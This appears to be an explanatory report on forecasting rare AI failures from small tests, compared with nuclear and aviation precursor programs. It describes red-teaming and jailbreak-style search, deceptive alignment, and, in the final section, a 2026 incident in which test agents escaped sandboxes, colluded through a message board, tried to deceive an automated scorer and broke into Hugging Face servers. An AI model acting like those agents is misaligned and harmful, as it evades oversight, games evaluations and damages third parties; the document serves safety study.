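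Here $a$ is −3.32 and $b$ is −14.28. The probabilities are $10^{-8}$, $10^{-4}$, $10^{-2}$ and $10^{-1}$, so the exponent halves each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In the test, even the worst query would almost always have produced a harmless answer. But among 100,000 queries in use, the developer should expect one with about a 10 percent chance of producing a harmful answer.

The forecast depends heavily on a few measurements. If the worst test query had an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 10 percent to about 1 percent. If that probability were 1 in 1,000, the forecast would rise to 38 percent. Fitting the line to ten points makes it less sensitive to any one measurement, but all ten still come from one small sample.

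### How accurate the forecasts were

Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and they tested its Claude models. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, a model without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out harmful information. In most experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing such information. They could calculate this without generating any answers by multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens (words or pieces of words).

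They also looked for misaligned actions using multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model would accept a temporary shutdown or resist it. Here the "queries" were 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a model when building a product with it.

The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten. The baseline assumes that the scores of all queries, ordinary and extreme, follow one bell curve.

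| Forecast | Tail method | Bell-curve baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the fixed harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries likely to draw out a harmful keyword | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance that the fixed sentence appears at least once | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned answer | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned answer | 1.05 | 4.1 |

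The researchers used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest probabilities in deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. To estimate the chance that the sentence appears at least once, they simulated up to 500,000 queries. This chance can be high even when each query carries little risk. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 percent.

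An average error of 1.7 means that the forecast was typically wrong by a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72 percent of these forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have been wrong by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. A developer who relied on a single forecast could therefore be badly misled. The errors for misaligned answers were very small partly because many of those probabilities were already high in the test and couldn't rise much further. When no tested prompt gave a probability above one half, the error was still only 0.19, or a factor of about 1.5.

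Whether a model produces a fixed sentence is a poor measure of harm, because the model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers therefore generated 100 to 500 full answers per query and checked them for a keyword. Their forecasts for the worst query in deployment were off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with a factor of about 3 when they assumed it would be no worse than the worst query in the test. This experiment is more realistic than the one with fixed sentences, but it covers deployments of only 1,000 to 10,000 queries.

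None of these experiments came near the scale of real use, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would require running that many. Jones and colleagues suggest that reaching such a scale would take only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating across six factors of ten, and their experiments covered at most about three.

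### When the tail changes shape

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on prompts that real users had sent to chatbots and that a public data set marks as toxic. They scored each prompt by the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts of the highest score were too low for all eleven models, which ranged from very small ones to one with 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they chose because the error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest score among 2,050. The forecast was about 60 times too low, even though it extrapolated to only about eight times as many prompts.

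They trace the errors to three sources. One is chance in the ranking, because the method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a 1-in-1,001 event, though it may be rarer or more common. With ten points, this tends to make forecasts too high, which fits the finding by Jones and colleagues that only 34 percent of their forecasts of the worst harmful query were too low. Another is curvature. The forecast will be too low if scores in the tail rise faster than a straight line, and too high if they rise more slowly.

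The remaining source of error is a rare kind of query missing from the test, which always pushes the forecast down. Suppose that, in the invented example, one query in 50,000 is in an obscure dialect and the model answers those queries harmfully 90 percent of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98 percent chance of containing none of them. The developer would still forecast a worst case of 10 percent, but 100,000 queries in use would include about two in the dialect. Fitting a better curve to the test's ten highest scores wouldn't help, because none of those scores come from queries in the dialect.

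Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small "test" and a large "deployment", make the forecast, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. Because a model could become more predictable by getting worse, they block any adjustment that would raise an input's risk score. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold on new inputs. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced it by a median factor of 3.3. The technique could help with known kinds of rare query if the training set includes them. If no one has collected any queries in the dialect, there is little reason to expect the training to make the model predictable on them.

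### Making harmful answers common

Forecasting the worst query requires an elicitation probability for each test query, which is the chance that the query produces a harmful answer. Estimating a probability of 1 in 10,000 by generating full answers takes tens of thousands of answers. Angell and colleagues reduce that number with importance sampling, which engineers also use to simulate dangerous cut-ins in traffic. They build an unsafe version of the model, collect its harmful answers, and weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

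To build the unsafe version, the researchers compare the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) on harmful and harmless requests. The average difference between the two is a direction associated with refusal, and partly removing it makes the model refuse less often. A model that is too unsafe would write answers that the original would almost never write, so they also mix in the original model's word probabilities or let the original finish the answer. An automatic search then chooses the settings that should give the most precise estimates.

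As an invented example, a developer draws 500 answers from the unsafe version and 100 of them are harmful. Each harmful answer is 2,000 times as likely to come from the unsafe version as from the original, so its weight is 0.0005:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{100 \times 0.0005}{500} = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

A sample of 500 answers from the original model would have a 95 percent chance of containing no harmful ones. In practice, the method reduces the number of answers needed by less than in this example, because the weights vary from answer to answer. In the experiments, it matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

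The researchers checked most of their estimates against 10,000 direct samples per request. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, that many samples would contain only about one harmful answer, so the check is imprecise. They also left out requests for which direct sampling found no harmful answer, so the comparison provides little evidence about the estimates for the rarest failures. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimate was 5 in a trillion, which is too small for anyone to confirm by direct sampling.

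The method also showed that rewording a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Another AI model wrote 25 ordinary rewordings of each request, without trying to trick the models being tested. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million for the original wording and 28 percent for the worst rewording. Direct sampling supported this pattern. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each wording 100 times, it gave at least one harmful answer for 11 percent of the 100 original requests and 61 percent of their worst rewordings. Testing only one wording per request can therefore miss most of the danger.

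### What counts as an unseen query

Angell and colleagues then used their estimates to forecast risk on other queries. If $F(\tau)$ is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability is at most $\tau$, and queries arrive independently, then the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is

$$\Pr(\text{worst query} > \tau) = 1 - F(\tau)^n$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 3 of 2,000 test queries each have more than a 10 percent chance of producing a harmful answer. Then $F(0.1)$ is 0.9985, and there is a 78 percent chance that 1,000 new queries include at least one such query.

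The researchers took $F$ directly from the test queries without fitting a curve to the tail. This avoids assuming a straight line, but it can't forecast anything worse than the worst test query. If no test query exceeds 10 percent, $F(0.1)$ equals 1 and the forecast is zero, however large $n$ is. The two methods could be combined, with importance sampling providing better estimates of the elicitation probabilities and a straight line fitted to those estimates extending the forecast beyond the worst test query.

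The forecasts matched the results well, but the test was easy. The researchers pooled all 7,725 rewordings, put a random 30 percent in the evaluation set and used the rest as the deployment set. Each original request had 25 rewordings, and the chance that all 25 landed in the deployment set was about 1 in 7,500. Almost every deployment query was therefore a rewording of a request that the researchers had already tested. Keeping all rewordings of a request in the same set would have better tested how well the forecasts carry over to new subjects.

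### When failures take several forms

Importance sampling can also go wrong on a single query, if the altered model fails in different ways from the original. Reichherzer and colleagues found this while testing their own method, which uses two versions of a model, one from before and one from after training to reduce some unwanted behavior. They reverse the effect of the training on each token's probability and then exaggerate the reversal:

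$$\log p_\alpha = \log p_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,(\log p_{\text{before}} - \log p_{\text{after}}) + \text{constant}$$

Setting $\alpha$ to −1 gives the safer model, 0 gives the earlier one, and higher values make the failure more common. The researchers measure the failure rate at a high value, where failures are easy to count, and extrapolate the logarithm of the rate linearly to −1.

They can get both the height and the slope of that line from one batch of answers. As $\alpha$ changes, the probability of each failing answer changes by an amount they can calculate from the two models, and the average relative change among the failures equals the slope. If the rate at $\alpha^*$ is $P^*$ and the slope is $s$, the estimate for the safer model is

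$$\hat{P} = P^*\,e^{-(\alpha^*+1)s}$$

In their main example, a model has to write a program that compares two secret codes without revealing information through its running time. At an $\alpha$ of 4.5, 124 of 1,024 attempts failed. With an invented slope of 1.5, the safer model's failure rate would be about 3 in 100,000. A slope of 1.3 would make it about 10 in 100,000, so even a modest error in the slope can change the estimate about threefold.

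Of 41 estimates compared with direct counts, some of which took hundreds of thousands of attempts, 37 were within a factor of three. A version of importance sampling did slightly better on short expressions, where a failure could take only one form, but sometimes did far worse on longer programs. In one case the true failure rate was 1.2 in 10,000, and two importance-sampling estimates were 60 to 80 times too low, while the straight-line estimate was only 31 percent too high. The altered model had written none of the faulty programs that appeared in the direct count, so importance sampling could not reweight them. The error margins did not reveal the problem, because their upper ends were still below 3 percent of the true rate.

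The straight-line estimates were also sometimes wrong, with one eight times too low and another five times too high. If the two methods give very different estimates, a tester can at least tell that one of them is wrong. All of this evidence comes from one small model writing short pieces of code. The method also needs internal data from two versions of a model, which outside testers often don't have.

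### Searching inputs and extrapolating from inside the model

These methods build on a problem that Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, called low probability estimation. The task is to estimate how often a model's output has some property, given a precisely defined source of inputs, when the property is too rare for random sampling to detect. Wu and Hilton used very small language models, with one, two or four layers, and random inputs such as strings of Spanish words. They estimated the probability that a particular token would be the model's top choice. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, which lay between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

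One approach, importance sampling over inputs, looks for inputs that produce the token and then corrects for how unlikely they were. The other, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find such inputs. Its best version splits the model's internal state into two parts and assumes that they vary independently. Suppose that the token appears only when both parts are extreme, and that each is extreme in 1 of every 10,000 inputs. In 65,536 runs, each part would be extreme about six or seven times, but probably never both at once. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of 1 in 100 million, but the true rate is higher if the parts tend to be extreme together.

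Importance sampling was more accurate on average, though it often gave an estimate of exactly zero. To score those cases, Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a tester wouldn't have those probabilities in practice, since they are what the tester is trying to find. They also show that the choice of best method depends on how the score treats different mistakes. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$ by

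$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1$$

An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4, with lower scores being better. This suits someone checking for catastrophes, who would rather overestimate the risk than miss it. Parulekar and Liu developed a third method that approaches the rare event in stages, much like the rare-event sampling of extreme summers. It often beat activation extrapolation when they penalized both kinds of error about equally, but activation extrapolation could do better when they penalized underestimates heavily, because it tends to overestimate.

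*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) later proposed general tools for sampling unusual outputs and estimating their probability. According to Angell and colleagues, its experiments mainly concerned the readability of text from a model trained on simple stories. None of these papers solved the much harder problem of estimating how often an AI agent carries out a dangerous plan over many steps.

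### Judges, and models that behave differently in tests

A method can count only the failures that its judge detects, however well it handles the tail. When failures are rare, even a judge that seldom makes mistakes can flag far more harmless answers than harmful ones, as with the car camera's false alarms, and the estimated rate will then be much too high. Importance sampling doesn't remove this error, because it estimates how often the judge would flag an answer, whether or not the answer is harmful. Missed failures are harder to notice than false alarms. A judge designed to detect weapon-making instructions may miss a subtle software flaw, and Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable model could cause harm in ways that the judge doesn't detect.

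The estimates also assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Wu and Hilton discuss deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model detects signs that it is being tested and behaves well only when it finds them. Drawing more answers to the same test queries wouldn't reveal this, because those queries would still carry the signs of a test. They suggest testing on a very broad range of inputs that includes anything the model might see in use, even if each input is extremely unlikely.

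Estimating the failure rate would be much harder if the test covered a far broader range of inputs than the model would realistically receive. If realistic inputs made up only a millionth of the range, a model that failed on all of them and nowhere else would have an overall failure rate of one in a million. The tester would need to estimate that rate reliably, using a definition of failure strict enough to exclude accidental mistakes elsewhere in the range, which could otherwise dominate the estimate. Nobody has shown that this works on a large model, which is a reason to want safeguards that don't depend on the model behaving well.

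### Forecasting compared with deliberate search

Testers can also look for failures directly through red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the model misbehave. The results are hard to turn into a failure rate. A program might find that a string of 20 apparently random tokens makes a model give dangerous advice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{90}$ such strings, so no ordinary user will type that one by accident. The same program might miss a politely worded question that causes the same failure every week, because it was searching among random strings.

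The strange string still matters if an attacker finds it and posts it online, because thousands of people might use it the next day. A forecast based on last month's queries would miss this. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they studied changes in the number of queries but not in the kind of queries, and that attackers adapt. An attacker can also repeat a request. If a request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer each time, 10,000 attempts have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one. Trying different wordings could be much faster.

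Forecasting can make the search for failures more efficient. Jones and colleagues considered a tester choosing between generating many attacks with a cheap model and fewer with a better one. Their forecasts picked the more effective option 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always making the more common choice. When the options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79 percent of the time. Extrapolation also reduces the need to cause many severe failures deliberately, which Schwarzer and Niekum point out could be dangerous even during a test if the system can act in the world.

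Wu and Hilton note that any method of finding bad inputs can also be used to estimate the failure rate through importance sampling, if the tester can calculate how likely the method was to find each input and how likely that input is in use. This fails when the inputs are too hard to find. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a code that anyone can compute from the input but nobody can reverse. As a variation, suppose a model fails whenever the hash of its input, written in binary, begins with 30 zeros. Searching would be no better than guessing, yet the model would fail about once in every billion queries, perhaps several times a day in a popular product. Someone who understood how the model worked could calculate that rate without finding any failures.

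## Precursors of rare accidents in nuclear power and aviation

Nuclear engineers can't measure how often reactors melt down by experiment, and they have very few real meltdowns to count. But they know how a reactor's safeguards work, so when some of them fail, they can calculate how close the plant came to an accident. Airlines also have few crashes to learn from, but their industry collects reports of flights that almost went wrong.

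### What counts as a precursor

The National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004) compared how several industries learn from partial accidents. It defines precursors as "the conditions, events, and sequences that precede and lead up to accidents". This definition is deliberately broad and covers equipment failures, human errors and outside events such as hurricanes. Taken literally, it applies only after an accident has happened. *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (Corcoran, 2004) describes a precursor as a situation with "some, but not all, of the ingredients" of a worse one. People can use that definition before they know whether an accident will follow.

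A hazard is a source of possible harm, and it can exist for decades without anything going wrong. A near miss is a precursor that would have become an accident if circumstances had been slightly different. Corcoran's example is a steam pipe that broke at the Millstone nuclear plant in the mid-1990s while the workers were at lunch. The high-pressure steam was a hazard from the day the plant opened. Any weak spot in the pipe was a precursor, and the break was a near miss.

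Even a fatal accident can be a precursor to another. In January 2002, a woman died in a Connecticut operating room after receiving nitrous oxide instead of oxygen. Three days later, another woman died in the same room in the same way.

Precursors are useful mainly because they are more common than accidents. Corcoran suggests, from what he calls anecdotal experience, that events become about ten times as common with each step down in severity. After a precursor, investigators also tend to find the equipment intact and the witnesses more willing to talk. But a precursor is ambiguous evidence, as the National Academy of Engineering points out. The failure suggests that the system is dangerous, while the absence of an accident suggests that it is safe. To weigh this evidence, analysts need to know how much protection remained after the failure.

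### Calculating how close an event came

Suppose that a reactor loses its normal cooling and has three backup systems, any one of which can protect the core. Each fails once in 100 demands, and the failures are independent. Then

$$\Pr(\text{all three fail}) = 0.01^3 = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

$$\Pr(\text{all three fail} \mid \text{one has failed}) = 0.01^2 = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

The second figure is a conditional probability, the chance of an accident given what has already gone wrong. If a plant loses its normal cooling and one of its three backups fails, the core is unharmed when the other two work, but the conditional probability of damage is 100 times higher than if the plant had lost only its normal cooling.

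The conditional probability is much higher if the backups can fail for the same reason. Suppose that on one demand in 1,000, a maintenance mistake disables all three at once, and that separate faults account for the rest of each system's 1 percent failure rate. Before anyone knows the state of the backups, the chance of losing all three is about 1 in 1,000. If one has failed for an unknown reason, the chance that all three have failed rises to about 1 in 10, because the maintenance mistake causes a tenth of each system's failures. This is a thousand times the figure for independent failures. If investigators then rule out the maintenance mistake and trace the failure to a fault in that one system, the probability falls to about 1 in 12,000.

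Records of partial failures can reveal such shared causes. If the backups failed independently, a given pair would fail together about once in 10,000 demands. With the maintenance mistake, the pair would fail together about 11 times in 10,000 demands. An engineer could detect that difference after far fewer demands than it would take to measure a one-in-a-million event.

### The nuclear precursor program

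The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has made calculations like these since 1979. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, traces the program to a 1978 review that urged the agency to use more operating data. The Three Mile Island accident made the work urgent the following year. The NRC already had such data because the law requires plants to report failures of safety functions and departures from their license conditions. It also keeps inspectors at every plant, and Sattison describes compliance as almost total.

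A contractor screens out about 85 percent of these reports, according to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). Analysts examine the rest, and for the more serious or complicated events they adjust a risk model of the plant to match what happened, marking which equipment failed and considering whether the crew could have repaired or bypassed it. They then calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. A second analyst checks the work, and the plant's operator has 30 days to comment if the event counts as a precursor.

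The calculation depends on whether anything challenged the safeguards. If the plant lost outside power, for example, analysts calculate the conditional probability of core damage given that loss. If a test merely revealed a broken backup system, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. In the invented example with independent failures, suppose that one backup was broken for three months and that the reactor loses normal cooling once every ten years. The increase is

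$$0.1 \times 0.25 \times \left(\frac{1}{10{,}000}-\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}\right) \approx 2.5 \text{ in a million}$$

According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, broken or degraded equipment counts as a precursor if it raises the probability of core damage by at least 1 in a million. An event is "important" from 1 in 10,000 and "significant" from 1 in 1,000. For events that challenge the safeguards, the lowest threshold can be higher, to exclude routine shutdowns. In March 2024, a transformer fire shut down the reactor at the Waterford plant in Louisiana. Analysts put the conditional probability of core damage at 6 in a million, but the fire didn't count as a precursor because the plant's threshold was 18 in a million.

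A significant precursor occurred at the Catawba plant in 1996. A transformer shorted out during a storm, and the plant lost outside power. Both emergency generators started, but a circuit breaker failed to connect one of them, and operators took almost two and a half hours to close the breaker. The NRC put the conditional probability of core damage at 1 in 500. The most recent event it lists as significant occurred in 2002.

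### What the precursors add up to

In 2024, US nuclear plants issued 165 reports. The NRC screened out 141 of them, analyzed the other 24 and found nine precursors (Hunter, 2025, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). A tenth came from an inspection finding about a failed generator for which the plant had issued no report. Two of the ten results were preliminary. A fault in a backup system can go unnoticed for months if the system isn't needed. Six of the precursors involved faults affecting emergency diesel generators, and these faults lasted between 93 and 274 days.

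The NRC found 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest ten-year total since the program began. But the count is a poor measure of risk, because two losses of outside power accounted for about 65 percent of the total risk. On average, each of those two contributed about 67 times as much as each of the other 72, so preventing one of them would reduce the total risk more than preventing half of the others.

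Precursors can also give a rough accident rate when no accident has happened. One simple method is to add up their probabilities $p_i$ and divide by the exposure $T$:

$$\text{estimated rate} = \frac{\sum_i p_i}{T}$$

In a hypothetical example, 100 reactors run for ten years without core damage. They have 60 precursors with a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to core damage and ten with a 1 in 10,000 chance. These probabilities add up to 0.0016 over 1,000 reactor-years, or 1.6 accidents per million reactor-years. If we counted only accidents and applied the rule of three, we could only show that the rate is below 3,000 per million.

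This much lower figure depends on the risk model. If one of the ten larger precursors came from an unrecognized shared cause and its true probability was 1 in 10, the estimate would be more than 60 times too low. Collecting more reports wouldn't correct the error unless someone used them to check the model.

From precursors in 1969–1979, the program's analysts estimated a rate of severe core damage of 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years. The estimate for 1980–1981 was about 14 times lower. Sattison attributes the drop partly to more reliable systems and added protection, but he warns against inferring a long-term trend from the program's reports, because its models and selection rules changed so often.

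### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

In 1977, a pressure relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Such a valve should open when pressure in the reactor's cooling system gets too high, then close again. If it stays open, coolant escapes. The staff temporarily misread the control room signals, but they stopped the leak before it damaged the core.

About a year and a half later, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and again the operators misunderstood what was happening. This time part of the core melted. According to the National Academy of Engineering, Davis-Besse's management had documented the earlier event and learned from it internally, but the managers at Three Mile Island did not benefit from that experience.

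Relief valves had stuck open before. Corcoran thinks few reactor engineers recognized the danger, because they would not have believed that operators could miss the symptoms or reduce the flow of water into a reactor that was losing coolant. They assumed that once a valve had stuck open, one safeguard, a competent crew, would almost never fail. The confusion at Davis-Besse was evidence against that assumption, so it was more informative than another stuck valve would have been.

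A relief valve failed open again at Davis-Besse in 1985, after the plant had lost the water supply to its steam generators. The operators closed a second valve to stop the leak and restored the emergency supply. The NRC estimated the conditional probability of core damage at 1 in 100, higher than for any significant precursor it lists from later years.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

Aviation had a similar failure to share a warning. On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood their instructions for approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, D.C., descended too early and flew into a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told United, which alerted all its pilots but had no established way to pass the warning to other airlines.

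The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others across the United States. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates pilots and can punish them, pays for the system, but NASA runs it.

That separation matters because the person who knows most about a near miss may be the person who caused it. A broken generator leaves physical evidence for an inspector to find, but if a pilot misreads an instruction and corrects the mistake in time, the pilot may be the only one who knows. A pilot who expects to be punished for reporting the mistake has good reason not to report it.

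Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes how the system deals with this. Reporting is voluntary, and staff remove the names of people and airlines from the reports. Pilots who report a possible violation receive limited immunity. The FAA can still act against them, but it can't suspend their certificates, so they can keep flying. The system excludes accidents and deliberate violations. Some pilots submit only a brief account that seems meant to protect them, while others describe dangers that involved no violation.

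Retired pilots and controllers read the reports, call the people who filed them for details and search the database for similar events. Because the reports come from the whole country, these reviewers can recognize a pattern where any one airline would see an isolated incident. In the early 2000s the system received about 2,900 reports a month, but it had the resources to log only 15 to 20 percent of them.

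Because the staff remove the airlines' names to keep the reports confidential, regulators can't use them to find a problem at one company. Voluntary reports are also a poor measure of how often something happens, because the number of reports can rise much more than the danger does. Bagian (2004), in *The Opportunity of Precursors*, describes a similar system at the hospitals of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Reports there increased 30-fold after the VA defined which acts could lead to punishment, though he says he can't prove that the definition was the cause.

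A single report can still be valuable. The VA once learned that "sandbags" filled with magnetic particles had pinned a patient to an MRI scanner. It had no earlier reports of such problems, so they looked very rare in its data. When staff visited hospitals and asked, they found that the scanners' magnets often pulled pens and paper clips out of people's pockets.

Collecting warnings also achieves little if nobody with authority responds. Analysts at the aviation reporting system noticed that skilled pilots had nearly lost control in the turbulence behind Boeing 757s, even when they followed at the prescribed distance. According to Tamuz, this information did not reach the right FAA officials, and the agency took no corrective action until the turbulence had contributed to several accidents.

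### Hindsight and false alarms

All of these accounts start from an accident and work backwards, which makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Bagian, a physician who directed the VA's patient safety center, points out that people on large projects often raise doubts at the last minute, partly to avoid blame if something goes wrong. He adds that the manager has to decide even if the data behind those doubts are poor.

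Corcoran claims that accidents without precursors are rare. His definition of a precursor is so broad that this is probably true, but it doesn't show that precursors are good warnings. Showing that would require knowing how often the same conditions occurred without an accident.

People did count precursors in the case of the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up in 2003 because insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. Engineers knew about such strikes, which appeared in 65 of the 79 missions with usable images. As the shuttles kept returning safely, NASA came to treat the strikes as normal. Yet by the rule of three, even 65 harmless strikes would still be compatible with a risk of almost 5 percent per strike. In 1993, ten years before the accident, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck studied whether foam could damage the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles badly enough to destroy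 it, and concluded that the risk deserved attention.

Most precursors don't lead to an accident. This is expected for nuclear precursors, since an event with a conditional probability of 1 in 100,000 should end harmlessly 99,999 times out of 100,000. A harmless outcome therefore doesn't show that the warning was false. But organizations can't respond to every precursor as if a disaster were imminent. Bagian writes that the VA could easily have issued 100 safety alerts a day but chose to send three or four a month, because staff would have started ignoring alerts that came so often. He accepts that a patient might one day be harmed by a problem that the VA had decided not to announce.

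### Accidents missing from the model

Ranking precursors by conditional probability works only for accidents that analysts have already thought of. In 1990, the NRC identified 28 precursors. It also identified 53 other events that might have been significant, but its analysts either lacked the information to assess them or could not practically analyze them. The models have improved a great deal since then, but most still leave out fires and floods that start inside the plant, so analysts have to assess those separately.

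The National Academy of Engineering warns that a precise definition of a precursor may be impossible for a new technology. Nuclear analysts can say that a failed generator is one step towards a meltdown because they have mapped the other steps, but nobody has a comparably complete map for AI systems. One partial remedy is to let people report anything that seems dangerous, even if it fits no category. The NRC's screening rules include such a provision for any event that an experienced reviewer thinks could have led to core damage, though the reviewer must still be able to imagine how.

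### Whether extreme events can be predicted

A deeper disagreement is whether the worst events give any warning at all. Didier Sornette, a physicist who studies financial crashes and other extremes, argues that some do. In many data sets, large events become rarer in a regular way as their size increases. Sornette calls an event a "dragon king" if it is far larger than this pattern predicts because a different mechanism produced it, often one that feeds on itself. For example, small cracks in a material under stress can join up until it breaks, and the sounds they make may reveal that it is close to breaking. Someone who understands the mechanism could then recognize the danger in advance.

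Taleb holds that people can't predict the most consequential events, so they should make systems robust instead of trying to forecast disasters. This claim is hard to refute with examples because, by his definition, a disaster that someone foresaw was not a black swan for that person.

The disagreement is therefore partly about how many large disasters have a mechanism that someone could detect in time. Hindsight makes past disasters poor evidence of this. Researchers would get better evidence by recording forecasts in advance and scoring them afterwards, including the alarms that no disaster followed.

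Precursor analysis requires less knowledge than Sornette's kind of prediction. Nobody at Davis-Besse could have known when or where the next relief valve would stick open. Operators at other plants could prepare for it if they knew only that a valve could stick open and that control room signals could be misleading. Precursor analysis can't help with an accident whose contributing factors nobody recognizes, and Taleb's advice is better for that case.

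## What the AI incidents of 2026 show about early warning

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running code, with little human supervision. The damage was limited, but the attack had several features of a more serious one: the agents got out of their test environment, they worked together, and OpenAI didn't notice for days. The attack is unusually well documented, so it is a good case for examining whether AI companies can learn from precursors as nuclear engineers and airlines do.

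### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet and from the other agents. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. A smaller share came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards.

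The agents began leaving each other messages in an internal service they shared for installing software. From July 8, they also exploited flaws in the service to reach the internet. There they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. They used these and weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems to run code on 41 of the company's servers and download four private collections of its code between July 11 and 13. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to Hugging Face, the only customer content they accessed was five data sets that seemed to be connected with such tests.

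OpenAI invited METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, to investigate with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 6 percent of them used the board if there were 20,000, and a little over 1 percent if there were 90,000.

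But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent joined in. The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but gave helping the other agents as a reason to continue. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances in the test but produce information for the others. METR thinks the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it ran for a very long time. Testing one agent at a time would not have revealed this group behavior, much as testing one driverless car at one dark traffic signal would not reveal a citywide backlog.

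### What the agents were after

An agent passed an ExploitGym task by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that proves it has broken into the target. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing the test and inferred that an automated scorer would reject these flags, so they started looking for ways to deceive it.

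METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, and that its main purpose was to find out how the scorer operated. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag. If so, the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

OpenAI describes the attack instead as an attempt to find solutions to the tasks, and IBTimes UK reports that Hugging Face's investigators interpreted it similarly. The motive matters for preventing a repeat, because keeping the answers off the internet would remove the reason to steal them but do little to stop agents from trying to learn how their work is graded. METR's account seems better supported, because its investigators could read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face mainly saw what the agents did on its own servers. The agents also had little use for answers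 to tasks that many of them had already judged impossible.

METR's evidence has limits too. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI reviewing about 1,300 very long records of individual agents, and they delegated much of the reading to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". A small fraction of the activity was missing from their data. They concentrated on July 7 to 13. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how the behavior arose in training and how well the company responded.

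### When the companies and the public found out

An event can serve as a warning only after someone knows about it, so the table gives separate dates for when each event happened, when the company learned of it, and when outsiders did.

| Event at OpenAI | When it happened | When the company found out | When outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents leave each other messages and reach the internet | May 12 to 26 | A team saw some of this around May 26 | August 5 |
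| An agent accesses a Medicare portal | June 18 | August | September 10, when OpenAI told the government |
| Agents take control of an internal software service | June 26 | An alert on June 27, the extent on July 5 | August |
| Agents attack Hugging Face | July 11 to 13 | July 19 and 20 | July 16 for the attack, July 21 for OpenAI's role |
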